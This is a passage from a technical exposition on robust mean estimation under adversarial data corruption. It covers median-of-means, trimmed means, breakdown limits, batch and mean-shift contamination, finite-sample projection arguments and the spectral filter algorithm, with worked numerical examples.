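When the tails are thin, median-of-means is less accurate than projection. For sub-Gaussian data its error is of order ε^(2/3), instead of ε√(log(1/ε)). With m points per block, the attacker can corrupt a share εm of the blocks. The block averages have a spread of σ/√m, so the corrupted blocks shift their median by about εm × σ/√m = εσ√m. If the clean distribution is skewed, the median of the block averages also differs from the true mean by about σ/m. Larger blocks reduce this second error but increase the first. The two are equal at m = ε^(−2/3),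 where each is ε^(2/3)σ. At 1% corruption that is 0.046σ, which is worse than the 0.032σ that projection achieves with only a bounded fourth moment, again leaving out constants.

If the clean distribution is symmetric, the error from asymmetry disappears and small blocks are best. De Juan and Mazuelas show that median-of-means then has error of order ε for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussian and some heavy-tailed distributions, such as Student's t. A defender who can rely on symmetry gets a better error rate than one who can rely only on thin tails.

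By contrast, the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme points at both ends, reaches the best rate for sub-Gaussian data and for finite variance, but on exactly Gaussian data its error is larger than the best rate by a factor of √(log(1/ε)). According to *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026), Oliveira and colleagues proved in 2025 that the trimmed mean is also optimal under weaker moment assumptions. So there is little reason to use projection for a single column of numbers. The case for it comes from high dimensions, where checking one direction at a time takes too long.

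### When half the data are bad

The bounded-variance guarantee, 2σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)), grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2, and a better proof wouldn't fix this. Steinhardt and colleagues consider an attacker who controls half the dataset and fills that half with an exact copy of the good points, shifted by some distance L. The data then form two identical clouds, and there is no way to tell from the data which one contains the good points.

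An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 7 doesn't break down even here, since its error on a given problem never changes. To rule out such estimators, statisticians usually require translation equivariance, which means that shifting every data point by some amount shifts the estimate by the same amount. Suppose a translation-equivariant estimator had error at most B whenever an attacker controlled half the data. Because the two clouds are shifted copies of each other, the same bound B would hold whichever of them was real. The estimate would then lie within B of both centres, so L could be at most 2B. But the attacker can make L as large as they like, so no translation-equivariant estimator of the mean can have a breakdown point above 1/2. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) gives an algorithm that reaches this limit for data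 with bounded variance.

A defender who can't tell which of two clouds of points is the good one can still pick one at random and be right half the time. Steinhardt and colleagues extend this to datasets in which most points are bad. If a fraction α of the points are good and those points are resilient, a defender can cover the data with about 2/α candidate groups and choose one at random. With probability at least α/2, the chosen group's mean is close to the true mean.

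### Attackers with fewer options

The floors above apply to an attacker who can replace any points with anything. If the attacker can only add points, the defender in Steinhardt and colleagues' method looks for any resilient subset that contains a fraction 1 − ε of the data. Such a subset omits at most a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of the good points, so the midpoint argument needs resilience to deletions of that size instead of 2ε. For bounded variance and 5% corruption, the error bound falls from 0.67σ to 0.47σ, though it still scales as √ε.

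The population limit falls to zero if the attacker can't control the noise and the defender knows its distribution. In mean-shift contamination, the attacker chooses a centre for each bad point, and the point receives the same kind of random noise as the clean ones. Badly calibrated instruments would behave like this if their readings were centred on the wrong value but scattered as much as those of good instruments. The observed distribution is the distribution of the centres, blurred by the noise. With unlimited data, the defender can undo the blur and find the true mean exactly, because it appears as a spike holding more than half of the mass.

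For Gaussian noise in high dimensions, every earlier method that could reach arbitrary accuracy took time exponential in the dimension. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first one that runs in time polynomial in the sample size, with up to 49% corruption. The algorithm starts from a rough estimate of the mean and gives very little weight to points far from it. It then uses the weighted data to find the directions that might still contain a noticeable error. It discards the other directions and repeats until so few remain that a brute-force search is feasible.

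Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, found that the number of samples needed depends on how much fine detail survives blurring by the noise. Gaussian noise is very smooth and wipes out most of that detail, so the number of samples needed to reach an error of τ grows like e^(c(ε/τ)²) for some constant c. Halving the target error quadruples the exponent. Laplace noise has a sharp peak, and on the order of ε²/τ⁴ samples per dimension are enough, up to logarithms. Uniform noise on an interval has sharp edges, and on the order of 1/τ samples are enough in one dimension.

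Some noise removes all detail below a certain scale. The 2026 paper's example is noise with a density proportional to sinc²(x), which has a central hump with ripples on either side. By the paper's criterion, the error for this noise again has a floor proportional to ε, which no algorithm can get below however much data it has. Even for Gaussian noise, an error well below ε is not achievable in practice, because reducing the error from ε to ε/10 makes the required exponent 100 times as large.

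### Sources of unequal quality

A defender often knows that some sources are more reliable than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupt. For clean data that lie within a distance r of the origin, they prove that the best achievable squared error is, up to constants,

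r² × min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of points whose corruption probability is at most t. The term 1/N(t) is the sampling error from using only those points, and t² is the damage that corruption can do to them.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 records, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted, and 100,000 records, each with a 20% chance. The error is about √(0.001 + 0.0001) × r, or 0.033r, with only the cleaner records and about 0.2r with all of them, so the defender does best to discard 99% of the data. If there were only 10 cleaner records, their sampling error alone would be about 0.32r, and using all the data would be better.

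The defender needs to know the corruption probabilities only to within a constant factor. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. It is therefore unknown whether discarding the less reliable sources wastes useful information in the Gaussian case.

A few fully trusted records can also remove the one-half limit on the poisoned fraction. In the example with two identical clouds, these records would show which cloud was real.

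### Data that arrive in batches

In many applications the data come in batches, for example one from each phone or each hospital, and an attacker controls some batches completely and the others not at all. The unavoidable error can then be much lower than when the attacker controls individual samples. For example, an attacker who controls 5% of individual coin flips can make a coin look fair whether it lands heads 45% or 55% of the time, so the defender may be off by 5 percentage points. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) uses a similar pair of coins to show that some error is unavoidable without batches.

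When the flips arrive in batches of 100, the share of heads in a clean batch is close to Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the attacker controls 5% of the batches, the Gaussian error floor of 0.13 standard deviations applies, or about 0.6 percentage points. In general, batches of m points lower the floor from order ε to order ε/√m, as Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved for distributions over a finite number of outcomes.

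Steinhardt and colleagues derived nearly the same rate from resilience by treating the average of each batch as a single data point. Their error is ε√(log(1/ε)/m), which exceeds the floor by a factor of √(log(1/ε)). Jain and Orlitsky reached this rate in polynomial time, as Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) later did in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*. The 2026 paper also proves that no algorithm with polynomial resources can do better in general if it learns about the data only through approximate averages, as many standard methods do. This is evidence that fast algorithms can't avoid the extra factor, which is modest, about 1.7 at 5% corruption.

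Batches help only if the attacker is confined to a few of them. If the same 5% of flips were scattered at random over batches of 100, more than 99% of the batches would contain at least one bad flip. The clean batches also have to resemble each other. In the guarantee of Kamath and colleagues, differences between clean batches add an error term proportional to the size of those differences. If the true rate varies by several percentage points from one hospital to the next, that term can easily exceed the reduction in error from using batches.

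## How can the projection work with a finite sample?

The guarantees so far assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, projecting in TV distance onto a set of continuous distributions, such as the Gaussians, can't help the defender choose among them. A draw from the empirical distribution always equals one of the n values in the dataset, while a draw from a continuous distribution does so with probability 0. Every continuous distribution is therefore at TV distance 1, the maximum, from the empirical distribution of any dataset, and all candidates tie for nearest. More data doesn't help, since even a billion clean points from N(0,1) are exactly as far from N(0,1) as they are from N(100,1).

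Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem either by weakening the distance so that it excludes contrived events like this one, or by keeping TV and enlarging the well-behaved set M until it contains the clean sample itself.

### Comparing only half-spaces

The weakened distance compares probabilities only for threshold events. The defender picks a family H of functions of the data and computes

D_H(p, q) = sup { |p(f(X) ≥ t) − q(f(X) ≥ t)| : f in H, t any number }.

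If H contains every function, this distance is TV. If the data are single numbers and H contains only the identity function, it is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance from the worked example. To estimate a mean in d dimensions, Zhu and colleagues let H be the linear projections of the data, as Donoho and Liu did for Gaussians. A threshold event is then a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut.

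The fraction of n sample points that fall in any one half-space is a good estimate of its probability, with a typical error of at most 1/(2√n). The defender needs good estimates for all half-spaces at once, including the one with the largest error. This is possible because half-spaces can split a sample in relatively few ways. For example, a straight line can divide 1,000 points in the plane in at most about a million ways, out of 2^1000 conceivable ones.

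The standard measure of this limitation is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of sets can split in every possible way. Half-planes can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions it is d + 1. The VC inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sample from P satisfies

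D_H(P, Pₙ) ≤ C√((d + 1 + log(1/δ))/n)

for some universal constant C. So the weakened distance between a distribution and its sample shrinks like √(d/n), while the TV distance stays at 1.

If H is a finite list of |H| functions, the gap has a simpler bound with explicit constants, √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 points and 99% confidence, the gap is at most 0.016 for one function and 0.031 for a million functions.

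By the same triangle-inequality argument as before, the distance from Q to the clean distribution P* is at most twice the distance from the data to P*, which gives

D_H(Q, P*) ≤ 2ε + 2C√((d + 1 + log(1/δ))/n).

Call the right-hand side ε̃. It replaces the 2ε of the unlimited-data argument.

### The mean-cross lemma

Under the weaker distance, more pairs of distributions count as close, so the largest gap between the means of two close members of M might grow. The midpoint argument can't rule this out, because it relies on the two distributions sharing most of their mass, and two distributions can be close on every half-space while sharing none. Zhu and colleagues replace it with what they call the mean-cross lemma.

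Let p and q be distributions on a line whose probabilities of exceeding any threshold differ by at most η. If we delete the highest fraction η of p and the lowest fraction η of q, and rescale both to total probability 1, then by the lemma the new mean of p is no higher than the new mean of q.

To prove it, take any threshold t, and write p(t) and q(t) for the probabilities of a value of at least t.

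1. The mass deleted from p came from the top, so p(t) becomes max(p(t) − η, 0)/(1 − η).
2. The mass deleted from q came from the bottom, so q(t) becomes min(q(t), 1 − η)/(1 − η).
3. By assumption p(t) − η ≤ q(t), and p(t) − η ≤ 1 − η because no probability exceeds 1. So at every threshold, the trimmed p has no more mass above t than the trimmed q.
4. A distribution with at least as much mass above every threshold has at least as high a mean.

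To use the lemma in d dimensions, take two members p and q of M that are within η of each other in the weakened distance, and project them onto the line through their means. Let p be the one with the higher mean on that line. Trimming lowers p's mean and raises q's until they meet or cross. Because both distributions are resilient, trimming moves each mean by at most ρ, so the original gap was at most 2ρ, the same bound as under TV.

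The two Gaussians from the worked example, N(0,1) and N(0.507,1), are 0.2 apart in KS distance. Deleting the top 20% of N(0.507,1) lowers its mean to 0.157, and deleting the bottom 20% of N(0,1) raises its mean to 0.350.

The proof uses only the weakened distance, so the guarantee holds for any corruption that changes the probability of each half-space by at most ε. Such a corruption may even change every row, as in the earlier rounding example.

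For other targets, Zhu and colleagues write the error as the largest average over some family of functions and use that family as H. The linear projections are enough for estimating both a mean and a covariance matrix.

### How many points this takes

The sampling term in ε̃ is no larger than the corruption term once n is of order d/ε², since √(d/n) is then about ε. With 1,000 dimensions and 5% corruption, that is 400,000 points, up to a constant factor.

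If C is 1 and we ignore the failure probability, ε̃ is 0.2 with 400,000 points. The bound for data with variance at most σ² in every direction is then 2σ√(0.2/0.8), or 1.0σ. With unlimited data it was 0.67σ. A hundred times more data would lower the bound to 0.70σ.

This guarantee is weak when there is little corruption. Even if none of the 400,000 points were corrupted, ε̃ would be 0.1 and the bound 0.67σ, while the plain average would typically be off by only 0.05σ. The bound is loose because the analysis treats sampling noise as if an attacker had arranged it. An attacker who moves a fraction √(d/n) of the mass can put it far out in one direction, which random noise hardly ever does. Under bounded variance, the noise therefore enters the bound as the fourth root of d/n instead of the square root.

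### Searching for the clean sample

The defender can avoid this by aiming for the clean sample instead of the population it came from. An attacker who replaces a fraction ε of the rows leaves the data within TV distance ε of the clean sample, and both are discrete, so TV is informative again. Suppose M contains the clean sample's empirical distribution. Projecting the data onto M then gives a Q within 2ε of the clean sample, and the midpoint argument puts their means within 2ρ of each other. The clean sample's mean is itself about σ√(d/n) from the true mean. The total error is at most

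2ρ + (sampling error of the clean average).

Sampling noise now adds a separate term to the bound, and this term is as large as it would be without an attacker. With 400,000 points, the bound is about 0.67σ + 0.05σ.

The argument requires M to contain the clean sample, but a sample can lack properties that its population has. A standard Gaussian has a fourth moment of 3 in every direction. Suppose we draw n points from it in d dimensions and measure the sample's fourth moment in the direction of the first point. That point is about √d from the origin, so it alone contributes about (√d)⁴/n = d²/n. With 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the contribution is about 1,000. For the k-th moment it is about d^(k/2)/n, so the sample's k-th moments aren't bounded in every direction until n reaches about d^(k/2). In 1,000 dimensions, that is a million points for k = 4 and a billion for k = 6. Averages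 in a direction fixed in advance converge with far fewer points, but here the direction depends on the sample.

### Linearised moments and small deletions

A single point at distance √d barely affects the mean, since deleting it moves the average by only √d/n, but the fourth power exaggerates its importance. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a function that equals x⁴ up to a cut-off and is linear beyond it. If the population's fourth moment is at most σ⁴ and n = d, the cut-off is 4σ. In the example with 1,000 points, the first point's contribution falls from 1,000 to about 16. In higher dimensions, again with n = d, its contribution to the ordinary fourth moment grows, while its contribution to the linearised moment shrinks. A sample size proportional to d is enough to keep the linearised moment bounded in every direction.

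The linearised moment still guarantees resilience. The earlier calculation bounded the average fourth power within the deleted part, which gave a bound on that part's average distance from the mean. This step works for any convex function, including the linearised one. If the linearised moment is at most σ⁴ and the deletion removes at least 0.4% of the mass, the resulting bound on the distance is below the cut-off, where the linearised function equals the fourth power. The bound on ρ is therefore the same as for a true fourth moment.

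When the population has only bounded variance, the defender also has to allow for rare extreme points. Suppose each of 100,000 points in 1,000 dimensions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing 10,000 units away in a random direction. These rare points add only 1 to the population's variance in any direction. But the sample will often contain one of them, and the sample's variance in that point's direction is then about 1,000. Deleting the point fixes this and removes only 0.001% of the data.

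The defender can therefore aim for the clean sample with a few points removed. Nobody has to find these points, because the proof only requires that such a subset exists. If the subset omits a fraction ε₁ of the clean points, the projection lands within 2(ε + ε₁) of it. At 5% corruption, omitting 1% raises the bound on the error in the mean from 0.67σ to 0.74σ, provided the remaining points have variance at most σ². In an early version of this idea, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if deleting half of a set of points hardly moves the mean, then at least half of the points form a core with bounded variance.

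### What the enlarged set achieves

The table gives the error rates that Zhu and colleagues obtain by searching for the clean sample. The rates are in units of the relevant σ, assume a fixed failure probability, and hold for projection under either TV or the weakened distance. The last column gives the number of points at which the sampling term equals the corruption term when d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants.

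| Assumption about the clean data | Set to project onto | Order of the error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | Resilient distributions | √ε + √(d/n) | 20,000 |
| Bounded variance | Bounded variance | √ε + √(d log d/n) | 140,000 |
| Bounded fourth moment | Resilient distributions | ε^(3/4) + √(d/n) | 90,000 |
| Bounded fourth moment, variance 1 in every direction | Bounded variance | ε^(3/4) + √(d log d/n) | 620,000 |
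| Sub-Gaussian tails | Resilient distributions | ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(d/n) | 130,000 |

Under bounded variance, the requirement falls from d/ε² to d/ε, or from 400,000 points to 20,000. Stronger assumptions require more points only because they leave a smaller corruption error, and reducing the sampling error to that level takes more data.

The rows for projection onto bounded variance matter most in practice, because fast algorithms can approximate that projection. It can achieve an error of order ε^(3/4), rather than the usual √ε for the bounded-variance set, because the clean variance is known to be 1 in every direction. If Q's mean differs from the clean sample's by Δ, then the roughly 2ε of mass that they don't share must sit about Δ/(2ε) away, which adds about Δ²/(2ε) to Q's variance. Removing the clean mass that this replaces lowers the variance by at most order √ε, because of the fourth-moment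 bound. So if M caps the variance just above 1, Δ² is at most of order ε^(3/2), and Δ is at most of order ε^(3/4).

Some of these guarantees weaken quickly when the defender wants more confidence. In the first row and the two fourth-moment rows, the sampling term carries a factor of 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability. Moving from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies that term by ten, and offsetting this takes a hundred times as much data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, removed this factor for the fourth-moment row that projects onto bounded variance. In their bound, δ instead appears in a separate term of order √(log(1/δ)/n), which is about 0.003 with 620,000 points and 99% confidence, a negligible amount here.

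### When the attacker sees the sample

Zhu and colleagues analyse the weakened distance mainly against an oblivious attacker and the enlarged set mainly against an adaptive one, who sees the sample before corrupting it, though both methods work against both attackers.

The proof needs only one change for the weakened distance. The VC inequality applies to the clean sample, which was drawn before the attacker saw anything. The attacker then moves the data by at most ε from that sample. Because the inequality covers all half-spaces at once, knowing the sample doesn't help the attacker find a badly estimated one.

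Zhu and colleagues let the number of rows an adaptive attacker may edit vary randomly, with an average of εn. To cover cases where it exceeds εn, they replace ε with (√ε + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))². At 5% corruption, 400,000 rows and 99% confidence, this raises ε from 5% to about 5.1%. The adjustment is unnecessary if the attacker can never edit more than εn rows.

### The logarithm under bounded variance

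No estimator can achieve an error of lower order than √ε + √(d/n) for data with bounded variance. Projecting onto resilient distributions achieves this order, but projecting onto distributions with bounded variance, as the fast algorithms do, gave an extra factor of log d in the number of points. In the table, this factor raises the number of points from 20,000 to 140,000.

*Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)*, the notes for a University of Washington lecture on 1 December 2025, puts this gap first on a list of open problems. Suppose n clean points are drawn from a distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction, where n is of order d/ε. The question is whether the sample very probably contains a subset of at least (1 − ε)n points whose variance is below some constant in every direction. The known proof needed order d log d/ε points.

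An example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose each clean point has one randomly chosen coordinate equal to √d and zeros elsewhere, so the variance along each axis is about 1. In a sample of 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, each axis gets one point on average, but some axis usually gets five or six by chance, which makes the sample variance along it five or six. In higher dimensions the most crowded axis gets more points, so the variance of the full sample has no constant bound unless n grows faster than d. But dropping points until at most four remain on each axis removes only about 0.4% of the data, however large d is. The open question was whether small deletions work this well for every distribution with bounded variance.

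Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2020 that an efficient algorithm can avoid the logarithmic factor by averaging the data in random blocks, as median-of-means does, and running a robust estimator on the block averages. The lecture notes' later claim that the best known efficient algorithms must incur this factor was therefore too pessimistic.

With block averaging, however, the corruption error stays at order √ε even when the data are better behaved than the defender assumed. At 0.1% corruption, √ε is about 0.032. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the same algorithms without block averaging have an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)), which is about 0.003 at that corruption level. So it was still worth asking whether the logarithm could be removed without averaging.

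In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, posted in November 2026, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson proved a theorem that gives the sampling term √(d/n) with no logarithm and no block averaging. The theorem concerns weights on the data points, but it can be converted to subsets by keeping every point that retains at least half of its original weight. This discards at most twice the allowed fraction of the data and roughly doubles the variance bound. The lecture's question leaves the constants open, so these factors of two don't matter and the answer is yes.

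Both the 2020 and the 2026 proofs first limit how much any single point can contribute to the variance in a given direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues bounded the fluctuations of the whole second-moment matrix, using a general inequality for random matrices that introduces a factor of log d. Oliveira and colleagues avoid bounding this matrix. If each point's distance along a direction is capped at B, its square can change at most 2B times as fast as the distance. The fluctuations of the capped squares are therefore at most a constant times B multiplied by the fluctuation of the sample mean, which is √(d/n) with no logarithm. A cap of about 1/√ε affects only a fraction of order ε of the points in any direction. With n = d/ε, the product of 1/√ε and √(d/n) is 1, so the variance stays bounded.

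The theorem also covers higher moments. If the defender knows the covariance, or knows that the variance is the same in every direction, the number in the fourth-moment row falls from 620,000 points to about 90,000.

Oliveira and colleagues also replace the dimension d with the effective rank, which is the total variance over all coordinates divided by the largest variance in any direction. For 10,000 independent pixels with equal variance, the effective rank is 10,000. For the earlier images, in which all pixels rise and fall together, it is about 1, so estimating their mean to a given accuracy relative to their spread takes no more data than it would for one column of numbers.

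## Can the projection be computed in high dimensions?

The projection can be hard to compute even with enough data. Suppose the well-behaved set M contains the distributions with variance at most σ² in every direction. The obvious method is to try every way of discarding 10% of the points until the rest have small enough variance. With 100 points there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten to discard, and with 1,000 points the number has 140 digits. According to Hopkins and colleagues, this search achieves the right error rate, but its running time is exponential in the number of points.

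Algorithms developed since 2016 reach the same rate in reasonable time. They find suspicious points by looking for directions in which the data vary too much, then gradually lower those points' weights.

### Why checking every direction is hard

The Tukey median, the deepest location in the data, is a classic robust estimator, but nobody can compute it in high dimensions. A location's depth is the smallest number of points that any flat cut through it leaves on one side. In the plane, a defender can find this number by rotating a line around the location and updating the count whenever the line passes a point. In 20 dimensions, flat cuts through a location can split 1,000 points in about 10^40 ways. According to *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009), finding the depth of even one location is NP-hard when the number of points and the dimension can both grow, and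 the Tukey median requires finding the deepest location.

The weakened distance from the previous section also compares half-spaces, so even measuring one candidate's distance from the data requires a similar search.

The direction of greatest variance is much easier to find than the worst half-space. The covariance matrix Σ is a d × d table that gives the variance in any direction v as vᵀΣv. The largest such variance is the covariance norm, and the direction that attains it is the top eigenvector. The power method finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by Σ. This works because each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of greatest variance.

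### Weights instead of subsets

The tractable version of the projection gives each data point a weight qᵢ and looks for weights that satisfy

0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/((1 − ε)n),  Σᵢ qᵢ = 1,  covariance norm of q at most σ′²,

where σ′² is somewhat larger than σ². With 100 points and 10% corruption, each point starts with weight 1/100, and no weight may exceed 1/90. One allowed choice puts 1/90 on each of 90 points and nothing on the other ten. Oliveira and colleagues note that every other allowed choice is an average of choices of this kind. The weights therefore turn a choice among trillions of subsets into a continuous problem, in which a defender can improve a solution by small steps.

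A solution always exists, because equal weights on the remaining clean points satisfy the conditions. Every allowed weighting also amounts to deleting part of the data, so it lies within ε of the data in TV distance.

Hopkins and colleagues explain why deleting points is enough, even though the full projection could also move them. Moving bad points to the mean of the data never raises the variance in any direction, so the mean is the best place to move them, where they carry no information. Deleting them instead raises the variance of the remaining data by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε).

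An older estimator, the minimum covariance determinant, uses the same weights but minimises the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is the product of the variances along its principal axes. This change makes the problem NP-hard. The advantage of the determinant, as Zhu and colleagues explain in their paper on quasi-gradients, is that stretching or skewing the data changes the estimate in the same way. No known efficient estimator has both this property and the highest breakdown point it allows. The methods below lack the property.

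### Why small variance is enough

Small variance guarantees an accurate mean, because outliers that move the mean must increase the variance in some direction. This holds even though the conditions on the weights don't involve the mean and a defender can't tell which weights belong to bad points.

For example, if a fraction ε of the data sits in a single cluster at distance L from the rest, it moves the mean by εL and adds ε(1 − ε)L² to the variance along the line between them, an increase of (1 − ε)/ε times the squared shift. With 10% corruption, moving the mean by 1 adds 9 to the variance.

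The general argument works for any arrangement of outliers. Suppose the remaining clean points have variance at most σ² in every direction, and let q be a weighting whose covariance has norm λ. Let η be the TV distance between q and the distribution that puts equal weight on each of the clean points, and let Δ be the distance between the means of these two distributions.

1. As in the midpoint argument, the two distributions have a deletion r in common, and forming it removes at most a fraction η from each.
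2. The clean points are resilient, so their mean is within σ√(η/(1 − η)) of the mean of r. The mean of q is therefore at least a = Δ − σ√(η/(1 − η)) away from the mean of r.
3. Removing a fraction η of q thus moves its mean by at least a. By the earlier calculation for deletions under bounded variance, the variance of q along that line is at least a²(1 − η)/η.

Since λ is at least this variance, rearranging gives

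Δ ≤ (σ + √λ) × √(η/(1 − η)).

In the running example, 10% of the data form a cluster at distance 100 and the sample mean is off by 10. With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the inequality requires a covariance norm of at least 841, and the actual value is about 901.

If q obeys the cap on the weights, q and the clean weighting can both be obtained by deleting part of the same data, so η is at most ε/(1 − ε). The last factor in the inequality is then at most √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which is 0.35 at 10% corruption. At that level, a weighting whose covariance norm is at most σ² has a mean within 0.71σ of the clean points' mean. If the attacker also deleted clean points, the mean of those that remain may be off by up to another σ/3.

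The University of Washington's lecture notes *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) stress that a defender can compute λ. If λ is small, the weighted mean is certified to be accurate, provided the assumption about σ is right. If λ is large, the defender also gets a direction in which to look for the outliers. A large λ doesn't prove that the mean is wrong, because an attacker can increase the variance without moving the mean by putting half of the outliers on each side of the centre. This false alarm does little harm, because the defender loses nothing by removing the bad points that cause it.

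### The filter

The filter turns the certificate into an algorithm. The version in the University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean μ and the weighted covariance matrix.
2. Find the top eigenvector v. If the variance along v is below a threshold, stop and report μ.
3. Give each point the score τᵢ = (v · (Xᵢ − μ))², its squared deviation from the mean along v.
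4. Multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest score among points that still have weight. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

A point with the largest score loses all its weight, and a point with half that score loses half.

Suppose 90 clean points have mean 0 and variance 1 along v, and 10 outliers sit at position 10. The mean of all 100 points is 1. Their variance is 9.9, of which 0.9 comes from the spread of the clean points and 9 from the gap between the two groups. Each outlier is 9 away from the mean and has a score of 81, for a total of 810. The clean points have an average score of 2, for a total of 180. Half of that comes from their own variance and half from the overall mean being 1 away from theirs.

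If no clean point scores above 81, the outliers lose all their weight in one round. The 90 clean points together lose 180/81, or about 2.2 points' worth of weight. If the clean points follow a bell curve, the new mean is about 0.025 and the new variance about 0.97, so the filter stops.

In the running example with 10,000 dimensions, one round removes the whole cluster, along with clean points that carry about 1.1% of the total weight. The error falls from 10 to about 0.0025, if we ignore sampling noise.

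### Why the filter doesn't throw away the clean data

The filter doesn't identify which points are bad, and it may take some weight from every clean point. But whenever the variance is above the threshold, the outliers have more than half of the total score, so the filter removes more weight from them than from the clean points.

The scores average to λ under the current weights, because the variance along v is the average squared deviation from the mean. For the clean points alone, the average is at most σ² + Δ², where Δ is the current error, because measuring from the wrong centre adds the squared distance between the two centres. By the certificate, Δ² is at most about λ/8 when the corruption is 10% and λ is much larger than σ². The clean points therefore contribute less than half of the total score, so each round removes more weight from the outliers than from the clean points. Since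 the outliers start with only a fraction ε of the total weight, the clean points lose less than ε over the whole run.

The University of Washington proof works for corruption up to about 13%. Zhu and colleagues tightened the analysis so that it works for any level below 50%, with the threshold

2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² × σ².

At 10% corruption, the threshold is 2.81σ² and the reported mean is within about 0.91σ of the clean points' mean. An attacker who knows the threshold can place the outliers close enough to keep the variance below it. With σ = 1, a cluster at distance 4.6 gives a variance of 2.8, so the filter stops at once with an error of 0.46. This is much less than the error of 10 that the cluster at distance 100 caused in the sample mean.

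The attacker can also slow the filter down. If each of ten outliers is a hundred times as far out as the one before, the farthest scores so much higher than the others that they keep nearly all their weight, and the filter needs a separate round for each outlier. But every round removes at least one point completely, and the filter can't remove many more clean points than bad ones, so it needs at most 2εn + 1 rounds.

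### The two breakthroughs of 2016

The filter comes from one of two papers that appeared independently in April 2016 and gave the first efficient algorithms to avoid an error of order ε√d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) achieves an error that does not depend on d at all. Its filter for Gaussian data either accepts the sample mean or finds a test that rejects some corrupted points and almost no clean ones. The paper also shows how to estimate an unknown covariance matrix along with the mean, with order d²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The resulting Gaussian is within order ε log^(3/2)(1/ε) of the true one in TV.

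Lai and colleagues used a different method, whose error still grows slowly with the dimension d. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, the error is of order ε√(log d). In 10,000 dimensions, √(log d) is about 3, while √d is 100.

An attacker can place a few outliers as decoys far out on both sides of the centre along one direction, which makes that direction the top eigenvector, and hide the rest of the outliers in a cluster at right angles to it. The error in the mean would then not show up when the data is projected onto the top eigenvector. The filter removes the decoys and looks for the top eigenvector again. Lai and colleagues instead split the space into two halves, one spanned by the d/2 directions with the most variance and the other by the rest.

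The attacker can't put decoys in every direction of the high-variance half. In the running example, if pruning removes every outlier farther than distance 100, then 10% of the data can add at most 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 to the total variance over all directions. If outliers added more than 0.2 in some direction of the low-variance half, they would also have to add more than 0.2 in each of the 5,000 high-variance directions, and the total would exceed 1,000. By the calculation for a single cluster, outliers that add at most 0.2 move the mean by at most 0.15.

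The ordinary mean is therefore good enough in the low-variance half. The algorithm uses it there, then prunes and splits the other half in the same way until one dimension is left, where it uses the median. Going from 10,000 dimensions to one takes about 14 splits. The errors are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras they add up to about 0.15 × √14, or 0.56, ignoring constants from the pruning. The factor √(log d) arises in the same way, because the number of splits grows with log d. The algorithm was practical from the start, and a run with 5,000 points in 500 dimensions took a couple of seconds on a laptop.

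### Why a non-convex problem turns out to be solvable

Minimising the covariance norm over the weights looks hard because the problem isn't convex. A convex function has a single valley, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. But the variance can have several valleys. For example, with one point at −1 and another at +1, putting all the weight on either point gives variance 0, while splitting it equally gives variance 1, so there is a hill between two good solutions. In larger problems, a downhill search might get stuck in a valley with a poor solution.

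A search can only get stuck at a stationary point, where no small permitted change in the weights lowers the objective to first order. Zhu and colleagues proved that for ε below 1/3, every stationary point has a covariance norm within a factor

(1 − ε)²/(1 − 3ε)²

of the smallest possible value. The proof is short. Moving a little weight to a point raises the variance along v in proportion to the point's score, apart from a constant that is the same for all points. At a stationary point q, moving towards the clean weighting can't help, so the average score under q is no larger than the average score of the clean points:

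λ ≤ σ² + Δ².

The certificate gives Δ ≤ √k × (σ + √λ), with k = ε/(1 − 2ε). Substituting this and moving σ² to the left gives

(√λ − σ)(√λ + σ) ≤ k(√λ + σ)².

Dividing by √λ + σ gives √λ − σ ≤ k(√λ + σ), so √λ ≤ σ(1 + k)/(1 − k) = σ(1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε). The same steps with the best possible weighting in place of the clean one give the factor in the theorem.

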